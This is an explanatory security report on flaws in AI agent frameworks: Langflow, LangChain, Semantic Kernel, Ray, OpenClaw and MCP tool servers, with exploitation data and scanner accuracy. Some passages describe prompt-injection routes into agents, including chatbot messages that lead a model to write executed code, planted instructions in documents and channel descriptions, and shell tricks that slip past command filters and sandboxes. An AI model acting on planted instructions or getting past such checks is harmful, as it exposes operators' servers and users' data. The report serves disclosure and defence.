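CVE-2026-13448 was another vulnerability in Langflow's public chatbot function. By the summer, Langflow barred public flows from containing components that run code, and it enforced this with a list of forbidden components. IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, found that the list left out several agents that can execute code. In these agents, a language model writes a program and the server runs it, so a visitor would presumably only need to send a message that led the model to write the code. Under the 1975 rule of fail-safe defaults, Langflow would list the permitted components instead.

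CVE-2026-19298 is the clearest example of guarding one entry point without fixing the underlying design. Operators could turn on a setting that allowed only administrators to supply custom components. According to IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) of August 28, the function built for custom components enforced this rule, but the ordinary function for building a flow also accepted component code, and neither it nor the later steps checked the setting or the caller's role. An ordinary user with an account could therefore run code on a server whose operator had forbidden it. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) reports that four days earlier IBM had disclosed a similar gap in a public entry point that other companies' agents can use.

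All of these functions lead to a step that executes Python. If each entry point has its own check, developers have to remember to add one whenever they create a new entry point, and Langflow created several as it added MCP, links between agents and an assistant that writes components. A check immediately before execution would cover future entry points too. It would need information about where the code came from and for whom it was running, and supplying that is a larger change than adding one line to one function. That probably explains why maintainers facing a critical report chose the smaller fix.

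Langflow had the same main fault as the ServiceNow case. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) of July 14 disclosed that Langflow contained a default administrator password and applied it at startup even when the operator had set a different one (CVE-2026-13446, severity 9.8, fixed in 1.10.2).

### Exploitation in late 2026

At the end of October 2026, CISA's catalogue included six Langflow flaws, three of which are in the table above. The others are CVE-2025-34291, in which Langflow did not properly check where a request came from (listed on May 21), CVE-2026-55255, which let one user reach another's flows (July 7), and CVE-2026-0770, which involved code from an untrusted source (July 21).

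VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, counts more exploited flaws. Reiter and colleagues list twelve Langflow flaws with reported exploitation by August 11, 2026, and eleven of those reports date from 2026. One of the eleven concerns a flaw with a 2024 identifier, so some attackers were working through old vulnerability records. VulnCheck's decoys logged more than 15,000 successful attempts using three of the flaws. One program can repeat the same attack thousands of times, so that figure is a poor guide to the number of attackers. The researchers also found hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers still reachable on the internet.

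They followed two intruders. One spent about two weeks installing tools and then collected credentials. The other got in through the 2025 flaw, a year after it was fixed, and used the server to mine cryptocurrency before looking for further targets. Both seem to have wanted money, and neither showed any interest in Langflow as an AI product. Sysdig watched a third operator use two flaws on one server in the same week. The first, rated 9.3 for severity, let the operator run code, and the second, rated 9.9, gave access to other users' flows. The operator worked hard at the first but sent only two requests for the second. That makes sense because anyone who can run code on the server can generally read other users' data anyway.

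Attacks continued into the autumn. On September 1, Arghire (2026) reported in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* that attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-0768, another flaw that lets strangers run Python. CrowdSec saw 275 internet addresses try to exploit a path traversal flaw in the last two weeks of August, although the fix had long been available in version 1.7.1 and later. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported further attempts against a critical flaw on October 18.

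On October 28, IBM disclosed two more critical flaws, each scored 9.8, in every Langflow version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. One was again in the automatic login. Trent explains that earlier fixes had shortened the administrator's session, but Langflow still gave one to anybody who asked. The other was the MCP flaw in the table. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) notes that a public testing tool could already check for the login flaw, though it did not run code. Nobody had publicly confirmed attacks using either flaw by early November.

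Version 1.13.0, released on October 22, turned automatic login off by default. In the previous version it was on, even though the developers' own description of the setting warned that it "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments". Operators who relied on automatic login must prepare their account for a password before they upgrade, or they may be unable to sign in. Each month of delay added to the number of people who would have to do this.

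### Other frameworks, the same confusion

Langflow openly runs Python code. Other frameworks run code, or do something close to it, in places where users may not expect it. Their flaws tend to start with data that the software trusts too much.

LangGraph, a framework for agents that work in several steps, saves an agent's progress in a database so that the agent can resume after a crash or wait for a person's approval. In CVE-2025-64439, a case of unsafe deserialization, the saved data determined what one of the loading methods built, so manipulated data could run code. The maintainers restricted the method to an approved list in version 3.0 of the storage library. In CVE-2025-67644, the part of LangGraph that uses the SQLite database pasted the names of search fields into its queries, which allowed ordinary SQL injection. The two flaws are worse together, because SQL injection can let an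 attacker control what the database returns, and LangGraph loads that data as trusted.

langchain-core, the base library of the popular LangChain framework, had a related problem (CVE-2025-68664, severity 9.3, disclosed in December 2025). When the library saves its own objects as text, it labels them with a reserved marker. It did not neutralize the same marker in data from users or from a model's reply. On loading, the library could then mistake outside text for one of its own objects, and in some setups reveal secrets stored on the server. A model's reply counts as outside text here, so a planted instruction in a document could be the starting point. The maintainers fixed the marker in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, and also tightened the loader's defaults, including one that had let it read secrets from the server's settings. Users whose programs relied on the old defaults had to change them,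 but the next mistake in the marker should do less harm.

Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a kit for building agents, could run a stranger's code through a search feature (CVE-2026-26030). Its Python edition includes a small in-memory document store, and programs can narrow a search with a filter. The store evaluated the filter as Python, although a filter needs only a few comparisons, such as "date after March". It checked the filter first, but the check let dangerous expressions through. Developers often let the model fill in search terms, so text from a stranger could end up in the filter. Microsoft fixed this in version 1.39.4 and advised those who could not upgrade to avoid the in-memory store in production.

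### Bug or product?

Software makers do not always accept that letting people run code without logging in is a flaw. The best-known dispute concerns Ray, an open-source system that spreads computing work over many machines, which many companies use to train and run AI models. In 2023, researchers reported that anyone who could reach a Ray cluster's control interface could submit work to it without logging in (CVE-2023-48022, severity 9.8). Anyscale, the company behind Ray, fixed other reported flaws but disputed this one. It said the missing login was a design decision, because Ray exists to run its users' code and its documentation tells operators to keep clusters inside a controlled network.

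In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using the open interface for about seven months. They had taken over machines to mine cryptocurrency and had access to passwords and keys. Oligo also said that many scanning tools did not report the CVE because it was marked as disputed, so some operators never received a warning. Anyscale then published a tool for checking whether a cluster was exposed, and in late 2025 Ray added a built-in login token, which was optional at first. A similar dispute has since begun over how MCP software launches commands.

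Anyscale's argument has some merit. A system for running programs has to run them, and an operator who gives strangers access to one has made a serious mistake. An internal login also would not fix every other weakness of a cluster on an open network. The missing login does little harm to someone who has read the documentation and runs Ray on a private network.

However, the argument only covers code from people who are supposed to supply it, and most of the cases in this section involve other people. Visitors to a Langflow chatbot don't need to send Python, and the feature survived when the maintainers stopped allowing it. Nobody uses a search filter to run arbitrary programs. Even when a product is meant to run code, requiring a login doesn't interfere with that. Jupyter Notebook, a tool scientists use to write and run Python in a browser, has required an access token by default since late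 2016 and still runs any code its user types.

Isolating each flow's code would protect more than requiring a login. The code would run in a sealed compartment, without access to the server's own files or to other people's flows. This takes little extra computing. Amazon, which built the open-source program Firecracker to keep cloud customers' code apart, reports that a compartment starts in about an eighth of a second and adds only a few megabytes of memory. That delay is small compared with the time a language model takes to answer.

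The engineering is harder. Firecracker runs on Linux, while many people try these tools on a Windows or Apple laptop. Components also need to reach databases, files and outside services, and the developer has to allow each connection separately, which removes some of the ease that made the tool attractive. A compartment also cannot protect the keys its own code needs. Code injected into a flow that answers questions from the sales database can query that database too. Isolation would mainly have limited the theft on Sysdig's decoys, where the attacker collected the whole server's settings at once. A company with fifty flows would then have to change one set of keys instead of all of them.

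When the maker leaves this work to the operator, the risk falls on the operator and on the customers whose records are in the connected databases. The operator may not be well placed to do the work. Sysdig suspects that data science teams install many Langflow servers outside their company's normal patching routine. Keeping a Langflow server on a private network also conflicts with one of the product's features, which is sharing a chatbot with outside visitors. Ray has no such feature, so Anyscale's position is easier to defend than it would be for Langflow.

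A secure default takes maintainers far less work than isolation, and they can set it once for everyone, while thousands of operators would each have to discover the problem alone. It is therefore reasonable to expect one even from free projects, whose maintainers owe an anonymous company very little. Langflow's change to automatic login in October 2026 was this kind of repair, and its developers could have made it as early as 2025, when the first flaw showed that strangers were looking for a way in.

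## What happened when one agent spread faster than its security work?

OpenClaw, an assistant that people install on their own computers, became the most-starred software project on GitHub a little over three months after its code was first published. Security researchers began examining it during that time, and by mid-May 2026 the maintainers had published 602 advisories. Most of the advisories that researchers have sorted describe long-known types of flaws. Because OpenClaw's code, fixes and advisories are all public, outsiders could study the flaws together and look for recurring mistakes.

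### A weekend project with three names

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released the first version in November 2025. It let people control a computer through WhatsApp messages, with Anthropic's Claude choosing the actions. According to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, it ran only on Apple computers, had no add-ons and drew modest attention for two months.

The project was called Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, until Anthropic objected. It became Moltbot on January 27, 2026, and OpenClaw two days later. In *Introducing OpenClaw*, Steinberger reported more than 100,000 GitHub stars and 2 million visitors in a single week. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest more than use. By February 15, Willison (2026) counted 196,000 stars, 600 contributors and 10,000 commits (recorded code changes). On March 3, OpenClaw passed React, a widely used library for building web pages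 that had taken ten years to collect 243,000 stars.

The organization behind the agent grew much more slowly. Steinberger was the only maintainer until January. When the project opened to outside contributors, it had no security response team, as Li and colleagues note, and authors could publish skills without review. In mid-February OpenAI hired Steinberger, and the project announced that a foundation would take over.

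### A login token sent to the wrong place

Users manage OpenClaw's gateway through a control page in their browser, which stores a login token that gives access to the gateway. In early versions, a link to the control page could include a gateway address. When the page loaded, it connected to whatever address the link supplied and sent the stored token there. An attacker who got a user to open a malicious link could therefore receive the token and take over that user's gateway (CVE-2026-25253, severity 8.8).

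The token carried administrator rights, so its holder could turn off the confirmation prompts and the sandbox, a sealed environment for the agent's commands, and then run programs directly on the machine. Mav Levin of the security company depthfirst, who discovered the flaw, told The Hacker News (2026) that these defenses "were designed to contain malicious actions of an LLM". They did not protect against a stolen token, because anyone who had it could turn them off.

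Restricting the gateway to connections from the user's own computer didn't help either, because the user's browser made the connection that leaked the token. Paperclip's local mode failed because it relied on a similar assumption.

Steinberger released the fix, version 2026.1.29, on January 30. CyberInsider reports that the control page now asks the user to confirm a new gateway address. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the CVE record appeared on February 1, and CISA had noted a public demonstration of the attack by February 3. The record classifies the flaw as "incorrect resource transfer between spheres" (CWE-669), not as a login weakness.

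After the January fix, advisories reported further flaws in the handling of the gateway's credentials. In March, GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026) reported that the Apple desktop app had put the token and password in the web address it opened, and that the control page then stored the token where browser scripts could read it. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) covered a message-forwarding function that could send gateway credentials to another address on the same machine. This time the language model supplied the address. A single function that sent credentials only to known gateways would have prevented both the January and July flaws.

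### 470 advisories in eleven weeks

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies the 470 advisories filed between January 31 and April 15. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by February 16, about four a day. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, more than twelve a day, while the maintainers were still merging the first fixes. The remaining 247 came in March and early April, at about five a day. The peak came just after the foundation's announcement, when the project still lacked a mature way to handle reports.

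The table groups the advisories by the component at fault. The last column shows whether the typical flaw could occur in a program without a language model.

| Component | Advisories | Typical flaw | Possible without a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | Stolen tokens, missing permission checks | Yes |
| Messaging channels | 119 | Changeable names accepted as identity | Yes |
| Command policy | 77 | Filter misreads a command | Yes |
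| Tool dispatch | 69 | Path traversal, SSRF | Yes, though a model often supplies the input |
| Sandbox boundary | 39 | Unsafe settings passed on unchecked | Yes |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | Unsafe installation and loading | Mostly |
| Text the model reads | 11 | Outside text treated as an instruction | No |
| Operating system, model provider, links between agents | 6 | Various | Some |

Three design mistakes explain many of these advisories.

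An owner can list the people whose messages OpenClaw should obey. Messaging platforms give each account a permanent identifier and also let its user choose a name. Thirteen of the February advisories describe cases where OpenClaw accepted the chosen name as proof of identity. On Nextcloud Talk, an office chat program, any user could take the name of someone on the list. On Telegram, a user can give up a name, and whoever claimed it next would have inherited the access. ServiceNow made much the same mistake when it accepted an email address as proof of identity.

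The developers had done this deliberately, for convenience. One of OpenClaw's automated tests confirmed that a listed Telegram name got through, and since the fix the same test checks that it does not. Programmers had written the connections to 15 messaging platforms separately, and each chose which field to trust. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all 13 flaws. The late repair also took more work than an early one, because the maintainers had to write a tool that converted the names in existing Telegram lists to permanent numbers. Otherwise the owners' contacts would have lost access.

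**Filters that check commands as text.** OpenClaw can restrict an agent to approved commands. Its filter checked the text of each command, but the shell, the program that runs commands, interprets that text by its own rules. The shell may join two lines into one or start a program that can act as many others, and the programs it starts may accept a shortened form of a forbidden option. Between February 22 and 24, the maintainers patched three bypasses, one for each of these behaviors.

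The usual remedy for command injection is to start a program directly, without a shell, and pass its arguments as plain data. That is harder for an agent whose users want it to run arbitrary shell commands, so this filter had a more difficult job than most. Rejecting every command it could not fully interpret would have been safer, but would also have blocked some harmless ones. Dragos's *OpenClaw Security Guide* found that bypasses of this kind recurred in each of the year's four waves of fixes.

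Each part of OpenClaw made its own decisions about whom to trust. A caller with permission to run commands could also rewrite the rules about which commands needed approval, because OpenClaw didn't treat these as separate permissions. OpenClaw also passed its sandbox settings to Docker, the program that creates the sealed environment, without checking whether they opened it to the rest of the machine. Until a fix that added 691 lines of code and removed six, the only protection came from Docker's defaults.

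Langflow had the same problem of guarding entry points one at a time. Suwansathit and colleagues show that in OpenClaw, the flaws in three advisories, none rated above high, also combined into a route from a model's tool request to running commands on the user's machine.

### How much of this needed a language model?

Judging by the affected component, about 14 of the 470 advisories (3%) depended on a language model. Eleven involved the text the model reads, two involved the link to the model's provider, and one involved messages between agents. In one case, OpenClaw copied a Slack channel's description into its trusted instructions, so whoever wrote the description could try to direct the agent. In another, a message sent between agent sessions looked like user input to the model receiving it. The fix labels each message with its source.

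The advisories that Zhang and colleagues collected show a similar pattern. Among the 446 they could use, the most common weakness was incorrect authorization, with 77 cases, followed by path traversal with 31 and command injection with 30.

Both results probably understate the role of the model. An advisory describes a fault that somebody can fix, and nobody has a reliable fix for a model that follows planted instructions, so a maintainer may reasonably decline to publish an advisory each time a model does so. Planted text can also trigger an old flaw, such as a path traversal bug in a tool. The 3% is therefore a rough estimate of the share of published flaws that could not have existed in older software, and is weak evidence of how attackers would get in.

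### Would scanners have caught the flaws before release?

Many software teams run static analysis tools, programs that read source code without executing it and warn about suspicious patterns. In a study named ClawAudit, Zhang and colleagues tested how well such tools would have done on OpenClaw. They kept 446 of the 602 advisories published by May 15, dropping 130 because they could not find the code change that fixed the flaw and another 26 because the affected files contained nothing the tools could read.

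Zhang and colleagues ran two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, on the code as it stood just before each fix. Semgrep looks for patterns in the code's structure, while CodeQL builds a database of the program and can follow connections between its parts. The researchers then added their own rules, written only from the 229 advisories published before April 1, and tested them on the 217 published later.

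| Scanner | Standard rules | With custom rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

Using their standard rules, the two scanners together found only 31.3% of the 217 later flaws. Zhang and colleagues explain that these rules target ordinary web applications, where outside input arrives in familiar places and passes through well-known functions. In an agent, a dangerous file name may come from a model's reply or an add-on. Semgrep's standard rules found none of 15 flaws in which a file link led outside the permitted folder, while the custom rules found 13.

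The scoring was generous because a scanner got credit for a warning anywhere in a file that the fix changed, even if the warning concerned something else. The percentages are therefore better for comparing sets of rules than for predicting how many bugs a team would catch.

False alarms are the larger problem. On OpenClaw's complete code in June, Semgrep with the custom rules gave 3,473 warnings and CodeQL gave 3,756. Zhang and colleagues checked 25 warnings from each tool and judged three of each 25 correct, or 12%. They counted a warning as correct if the code matched the pattern the rule describes, whether or not anybody could exploit it. A sample of 50 is too small to fix the rate precisely, but at ten minutes per warning, one person would need about 580 hours to read Semgrep's list.

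A team running both standard scanners before OpenClaw's relaunch would probably have missed most of these flaws. The custom rules could not have helped, since Zhang and colleagues derived them from flaws others had already found. The rules also did worse on flaws that depend on the developer's intent. If a list of forbidden programs lacks an entry, the code looks exactly like correct code, and even with custom rules the scanners found no more than half of such flaws.

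Narrow rules look more useful. All six correct warnings in the sample came from them, and none came from the broad rules that caused most of the noise. OpenClaw's maintainers reached a similar conclusion. *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading*, a post on OpenClaw's blog, describes 148 precise rules, each based on an advisory, a report or a review finding, that check every proposed change to the code. These rules stop known mistakes from returning, but people still have to find each kind of mistake once. For a new project, a shared identity check and a shared file-access library are probably a better place to start than a scanner.

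### Why the counts of exposed installations disagree

Published figures for exposed OpenClaw installations range from about a thousand to half a million. Part of the spread is real growth, since CyberInsider reports a rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in the last week of January alone. The rest comes mostly from differences in what people counted. Li and colleagues collect three figures from late March:

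- More than 500,000 installations faced the internet, meaning that a scanner could reach them from outside.
- More than 30,000 exposed installations had serious security risks.
- More than 15,000 were open to a known flaw that allows remote code execution.

By that evidence, only the last group had a flaw that a stranger could use right away. An installation can be reachable and still require a good password, as a bank's website does. On these numbers, roughly 3% of the reachable installations were open to known flaws, but the figures may come from different scans, so the ratio is approximate.

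The half-million figure is also uncertain. OpenClaw's gateway accepts only local connections unless someone changes that setting or installs it in a way that overrides it. Li and colleagues put the number of monthly users at more than 3 million in late April. If both numbers are right, about one installation in six was reachable from the internet, which is high but possible for a program that many people run on rented servers. Scanners count network addresses, and one installation can appear at several addresses over time, so repeated scans may count it more than once. The project also had three names in one week, which may have made it harder to recognize.

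All of these counts leave out most of the people at risk from CVE-2026-25253. Attackers could exploit that flaw on a laptop that scanners couldn't detect, as long as its owner had logged in to the control page and then opened a malicious link. Exposure counts are useful for flaws such as a missing login on an open network, and the 15,000 figure is the most relevant one for those.

### How the code was written and reviewed

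AI tools wrote much of the incoming code. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), the maintainers describe thousands of proposed changes, some from contributors who had automated the work and opened hundreds at once. Steinberger calls them "prompt requests". Many first-time contributors whose changes the project accepted were not developers. They had asked an agent to write the change, and a maintainer helped them finish it.

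The maintainers allowed AI-written code but asked for evidence that the contributor had thought about the feature, such as screenshots of tests or the conversation with the agent. They also used AI tools to review the submissions. Other signals of trust failed. The project displayed each contributor's number of accepted changes as a badge, so some people copied other contributors' proposals to raise their count.

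The number of code changes limits what any review can achieve. OpenClaw had more than 80,000 commits by August 26, up from 10,000 in mid-February, an average of roughly 365 a day. Many were surely small or automatic, but a small team cannot read that many changes closely. It is less clear that the speed caused the flaws, since several of the worst came from early design choices.

### What the maintainers changed

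Steinberger gives the fullest account in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, on OpenClaw's blog. Between January 10 and April 30 the project received 1,309 security reports, about twelve a day. The maintainers published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. They closed 95 of the 109 reports submitted as critical. In a typical bad report, someone noted that the agent runs commands and called this remote code execution.

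OpenClaw's maintainers responded with a written trust model defining which behavior is expected and which is a flaw. It assumes one trusted person per agent, and it counts anyone who logs in to the gateway as the operator and installed plugins as trusted code. Anyscale took a similar position on Ray, and the same caution applies, because the share of "invalid" reports depends on a document the maintainers wrote. Still, OpenClaw published 535 advisories in under four months, so it was not using the document to hide its flaws.

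Steinberger also lists practical changes:

- Releases had depended on him alone. A second person now takes part, and each release goes through scripted checks and a sign-off.
- Automated tests run the agent from start to finish on every proposed change.
- The maintainers moved functions out of the core program into plugins, which leaves less code that every user must run.
- Stored secrets moved toward references, so that a password need not appear in a prompt or a log.

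The post on the project's security plans addresses the design mistakes more directly. The maintainers collected their safe file-handling methods into one library for the core program and plugins to share. The command filter now checks commands nested inside common wrappers and rejects forms of PowerShell, the Windows command language, that it cannot interpret. The maintainers also want fewer confirmation prompts, because users who see too many stop reading them and approve everything. According to Li and colleagues, Microsoft's researchers had found that most users already let OpenClaw approve actions automatically.

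Changing the defaults was harder. Steinberger wrote that the project had tightened its lists of permitted users and accepted that some features would break for people with simple home setups. Users complained when the maintainers restricted which files the agent could reach. In November 2026 Dragos, whose site earns money from referral links, still described the defaults as permissive, especially those that control how much one agent can see of another's sessions. Owners have to choose the stricter settings themselves.

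Steinberger credits Nvidia with contributing engineering time to the security work early on, and Microsoft, GitHub, Tencent and OpenAI with further support. According to the list of posts on OpenClaw's blog, the security company Trail of Bits later audited OpenClaw through an OpenAI program called Patch the Planet, and the project added a public page for security updates and a slower release channel for important work. The list also includes OpenClaw Multiplayer and an enterprise edition. If several people share one agent, the maintainers can no longer assume a single trusted operator, and weak separation between users, which they could once treat as expected behavior, becomes a real flaw.

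### The latest totals

The advisory counts are more consistent than they look. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 by April 15, Steinberger 535 by April 30, and Zhang and colleagues 602 by May 15, a steady increase of four or five a day. In November, Dragos reported 300 published advisories, of which 153 were high severity, 132 medium and 15 low. All 300 are dated June 30 or September 11, so they should add to the earlier 602 rather than replace them, bringing the total to about 900. The total may be higher, because 300 could be the maximum that a listing shows.

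The maintainers now publish advisories in batches. Version 2026.8.1 alone fixed 153 of the 300 flaws, and the larger batch of 225 advisories came out on September 11. If the version number reflects its release date, as it did in January, many users had several weeks to update before the descriptions appeared. Attackers could still have studied the public code, but they would have had to work out which changes were security fixes. Langflow's users had no such head start in March, when the advisory came out four weeks before the finished release.

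## How safe are the tool servers and skills that agents install?

OpenClaw's maintainers treat installed plugins as trusted code, so an agent's safety depends partly on add-ons that other people wrote. In the most careful large sweep of tool servers, an estimated 3% to 9% of open-source projects contained a flaw an attacker could exploit. That is far below the 43% and 82% often cited in articles, but it still means hundreds of unsafe servers. Many servers on the internet also require no login. Skills were in worse shape in early February 2026, when about one in eight on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, was malicious.

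### MCP began without a login

A tool server can run on the user's own computer or on a remote one. The AI application, which MCP calls the client, starts a local server and exchanges messages with it directly. A login would add little protection to a local server, because anyone who can talk to it can usually run programs on that computer already. The client connects to a remote server over a network, so a missing login can leave the server's tools open to anyone.

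The first Model Context Protocol (2024) specification, from November 2024, left authentication and authorization out of the core protocol. Clients and servers could agree on their own method, and the project asked for ideas on adding one to the protocol. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, attribute the gap to MCP's origins as a tool for local connections.

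Four revisions have since added rules based on OAuth, the standard behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". In OAuth, the user logs in at a separate service and approves the application's request. The service gives the application a token, a temporary credential that covers only what the user approved, and the application never sees the password.

- In March 2025, the second Model Context Protocol (2025) specification introduced the OAuth framework for servers that clients reach over a network.
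- In June 2025, the Model Context Protocol revision required clients to name the server for which they want a token, so that a malicious server cannot collect tokens meant for another one. Parecki (2025), an identity specialist at Okta, noted that tool servers also no longer had to issue tokens or log users in themselves.
- In November 2025, the Model Context Protocol revision let servers request permissions step by step, so a client need not ask for everything at the start. According to Auth0 (2026), it also asked clients to get the user's consent before installing or running a local server.
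- In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) revision required clients to check which login service sent a reply, if the reply names one, and never to reuse a credential at a different service.

Authorization is still optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says network servers "SHOULD" follow the OAuth rules, and in technical standards "SHOULD" means a recommendation that allows exceptions. It says local servers should take their credentials from the computer's settings instead.

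A remote server that offers only public data, such as weather forecasts, can reasonably skip the login. For a server that can read customer records, the 1975 rule of fail-safe defaults would require a login unless the developer declared the server public. The official developer kits could turn on login by default for every new network server, whereas stricter written rules would not make anyone comply. This default would reach many people, since Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of the kits a month.

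### How many servers have no login

Published estimates of how often servers lack a login differ widely. Zhou and colleagues and *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested live servers on the internet, while TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* and Kraishan's *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) relied on published code.

| Study | Servers examined | Result | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | 41% | Anyone can use the tools |
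| *Exposed by Design* | 414 live servers | 92% | No OAuth, though some have a fixed key |
| TrendAI | 9,695 open-source projects | 37% | No login, and no other problem found |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers in the official registry | 10% | Code that seems to open a network connection without a login |

The 41% figure is the best estimate for remote servers, because Zhou and colleagues contacted each server and checked whether it required credentials. The 92% figure does not mean "no login", although *Exposed by Design* found that some of the fixed keys were empty or easy to guess. Kraishan's figure is low partly because many servers in the registry run only locally and open no network connection.

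Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them. One, however, let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records in a company's internal customer database, including names, phone numbers and addresses (CVE-2025-61510). *Exposed by Design* also found 687 tools that would run operating system commands for anyone who connected. Attackers can use the computing power of even a demonstration server, as they did when they mined cryptocurrency on a Langflow server.

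OAuth does not guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. In 97% of these servers, at least one flaw involved dynamic client registration, which lets any application sign itself up with the login service automatically. This is convenient because many different programs act as MCP clients, but an attacker can also register an application and then try to trick a user into approving it. The researchers could test only servers that offered this kind of registration, so the 119 were not a random sample. Under the July 2026 revision, developers should not use dynamic client registration in new software, but it remains available for older systems.

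### Where 43% and 82% come from

In March 2025, the security company Equixly reported in *MCP Servers* (2025) that 43% of the implementations it had tested contained command injection flaws. It tested some of the most popular servers but did not say how many, so the 43% could mean three servers out of seven or dozens of servers. The other shares were 30% for SSRF, 22% for path traversal and 5% for everything else, and the four add up to 100%. Since one server can have several flaws, these look more like shares of the flaws found than shares of servers. If so, they do not show how many servers were vulnerable.

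An unrelated 43% figure is also cited. Kumar's *MCP Security Statistics 2026* reports that 13 of 30 CVEs published for MCP servers in a 60-day period in early 2026 involved command injection. This figure describes the mix of reported flaws but doesn't measure how common they are.

The 82% comes from the security company Endor Labs. Plate and Compagna (2025) wrote in *State of Dependency Management 2025* that 82% of MCP servers use sensitive functions that need careful security controls. Kennedy (2026), in *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure*, writes that 82% of 2,614 implementations use file operations prone to path traversal. Even a carefully written server could fall into this group if it opens files. The figure is a reasonable guide to where a reviewer should look. Kumar, however, writes that independent scans find "exploitable flaws" in 30% to 82% of public servers, which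 treats the use of risky functions as a confirmed flaw.

### How false alarms inflate a small rate

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 tool servers have a command injection flaw, a rate of 1%. A scanner finds all 10 but also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 safe servers, or about 50. The scanner's owner reports about 60 vulnerable servers, or 6%, but only about one in six of those warnings is correct.

False warnings distort the measured rate more when the flaw is rare. If 200 of the 1,000 servers had the flaw, the same scanner would flag 240, and five out of six warnings would be correct. A published rate therefore means little unless somebody has checked a sample of the warnings.

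Kraishan did this for the official MCP registry, scanning each server's code with 31 text patterns for eight types of weakness and then judging 294 of the warnings by hand. Only 7 of 42 command injection warnings were real, the same one in six as in the example. A text pattern can find a dangerous function but often can't show whether a stranger's input reaches it. Patterns for simpler mistakes were right much more often, with 30 of 42 warnings correct for missing logins and 39 of 42 for dependencies without a fixed version.

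Correcting for false alarms lowered the share of servers with a serious weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. One person judged all the cases and counted unclear ones as false alarms, so the true share may be somewhat higher. Enkrypt AI, a security vendor, reported command injection in 28% of more than 1,000 servers. If its scanner was no more accurate than Kraishan's, the true rate would be nearer 5%.

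Scanners raise so many false alarms about tool servers because the servers' normal work looks like an attack. Database tools are supposed to run queries, and terminal tools to run commands. Commit's *We Scanned 19 MCP Servers. Here's What We Found* describes 862 warnings about popular servers, most of them false. Eight servers got the worst possible score of 100, often because of test files or bundled libraries, but none of the eight had a critical flaw in the code that users run. A server with a confirmed SQL injection flaw got a better score, 73.

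Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a flaw. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), researchers checked 41 of 377 flagged servers by hand and found only four false alarms. They counted a flaw as real whenever a tool passed unchecked input to a dangerous function. By that standard, a terminal tool that does what its users want could count as vulnerable.

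### What the 19,000-project sweep found

Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, used language models to search more than 19,000 open-source MCP projects. They work for TrendAI, the AI security business of Trend Micro, and they narrowed the results in four steps:

1. A Gemini model read the code and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities.
2. The same model reviewed its own reports critically, which left just over 15,000.
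3. A Claude model examined a random 2,287 of these and kept 438.
4. People checked the 438 and judged 93 exploitable.

Only 4.1% of the 438 sampled warnings proved correct when checked. More than half were wrong because the model had ignored the context. For example, it sometimes warned that SQL injection would let an attacker change a database when the tool already let its users do that. The 93 real flaws were mostly of old types, with SQL injection at 26%, remote code execution at 22.5% and path traversal at 19%.

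Oliveira and Fiser then applied the 4.1% to 19,000 projects and estimated that about 770 are exploitable, with a range of 600 to 1,650 (3.1% to 8.6%). The top of the range assumes that the Claude model discarded many real flaws. The calculation has a weak point, because 4.1% is a share of warnings, not of projects. Applying it to the 15,000 warnings gives about 610 flaws. Some projects have several, so fewer than 610 projects would be affected, or at most about 3%. Making the same allowance for discarded flaws would raise this to about 5%. The sweep also missed any flaw that the first model overlooked, and it deliberately left out missing logins. The range is still the best available for flaws in the code, though its middle is probably too high.

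TrendAI's follow-up study, published in June 2026, compared these results with the information in four MCP directories. It matched 9,695 servers and catalogued 4,982 issues in 2,259 of them (23%). Of these issues, 2,054 are missing logins. TrendAI calls the issues confirmed, but they come from the earlier audit, in which people had confirmed only 93 flaws, so most of them must be unchecked.

The study found almost no difference in the average number of issues between popular and obscure servers, or between servers with and without a directory's "verified" badge. The badge result is plausible because some directories check only who owns a server or how much attention it gets. False alarms could also hide a real difference, since careful and careless developers both get them.

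Kraishan's results are slightly more favorable to popular servers. GitHub stars alone did not predict warnings, but after accounting for code size and several other factors, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a server's stars was associated with 22% lower odds of a serious warning. If Kraishan used natural logarithms, a server with 1,000 stars would have about a third of the odds of a similar server with 10 stars. However, popular servers often have more code, so more can go wrong. If two servers do the same job, users should probably choose the smaller one, other things being equal.

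### Flaws in official and widely used components

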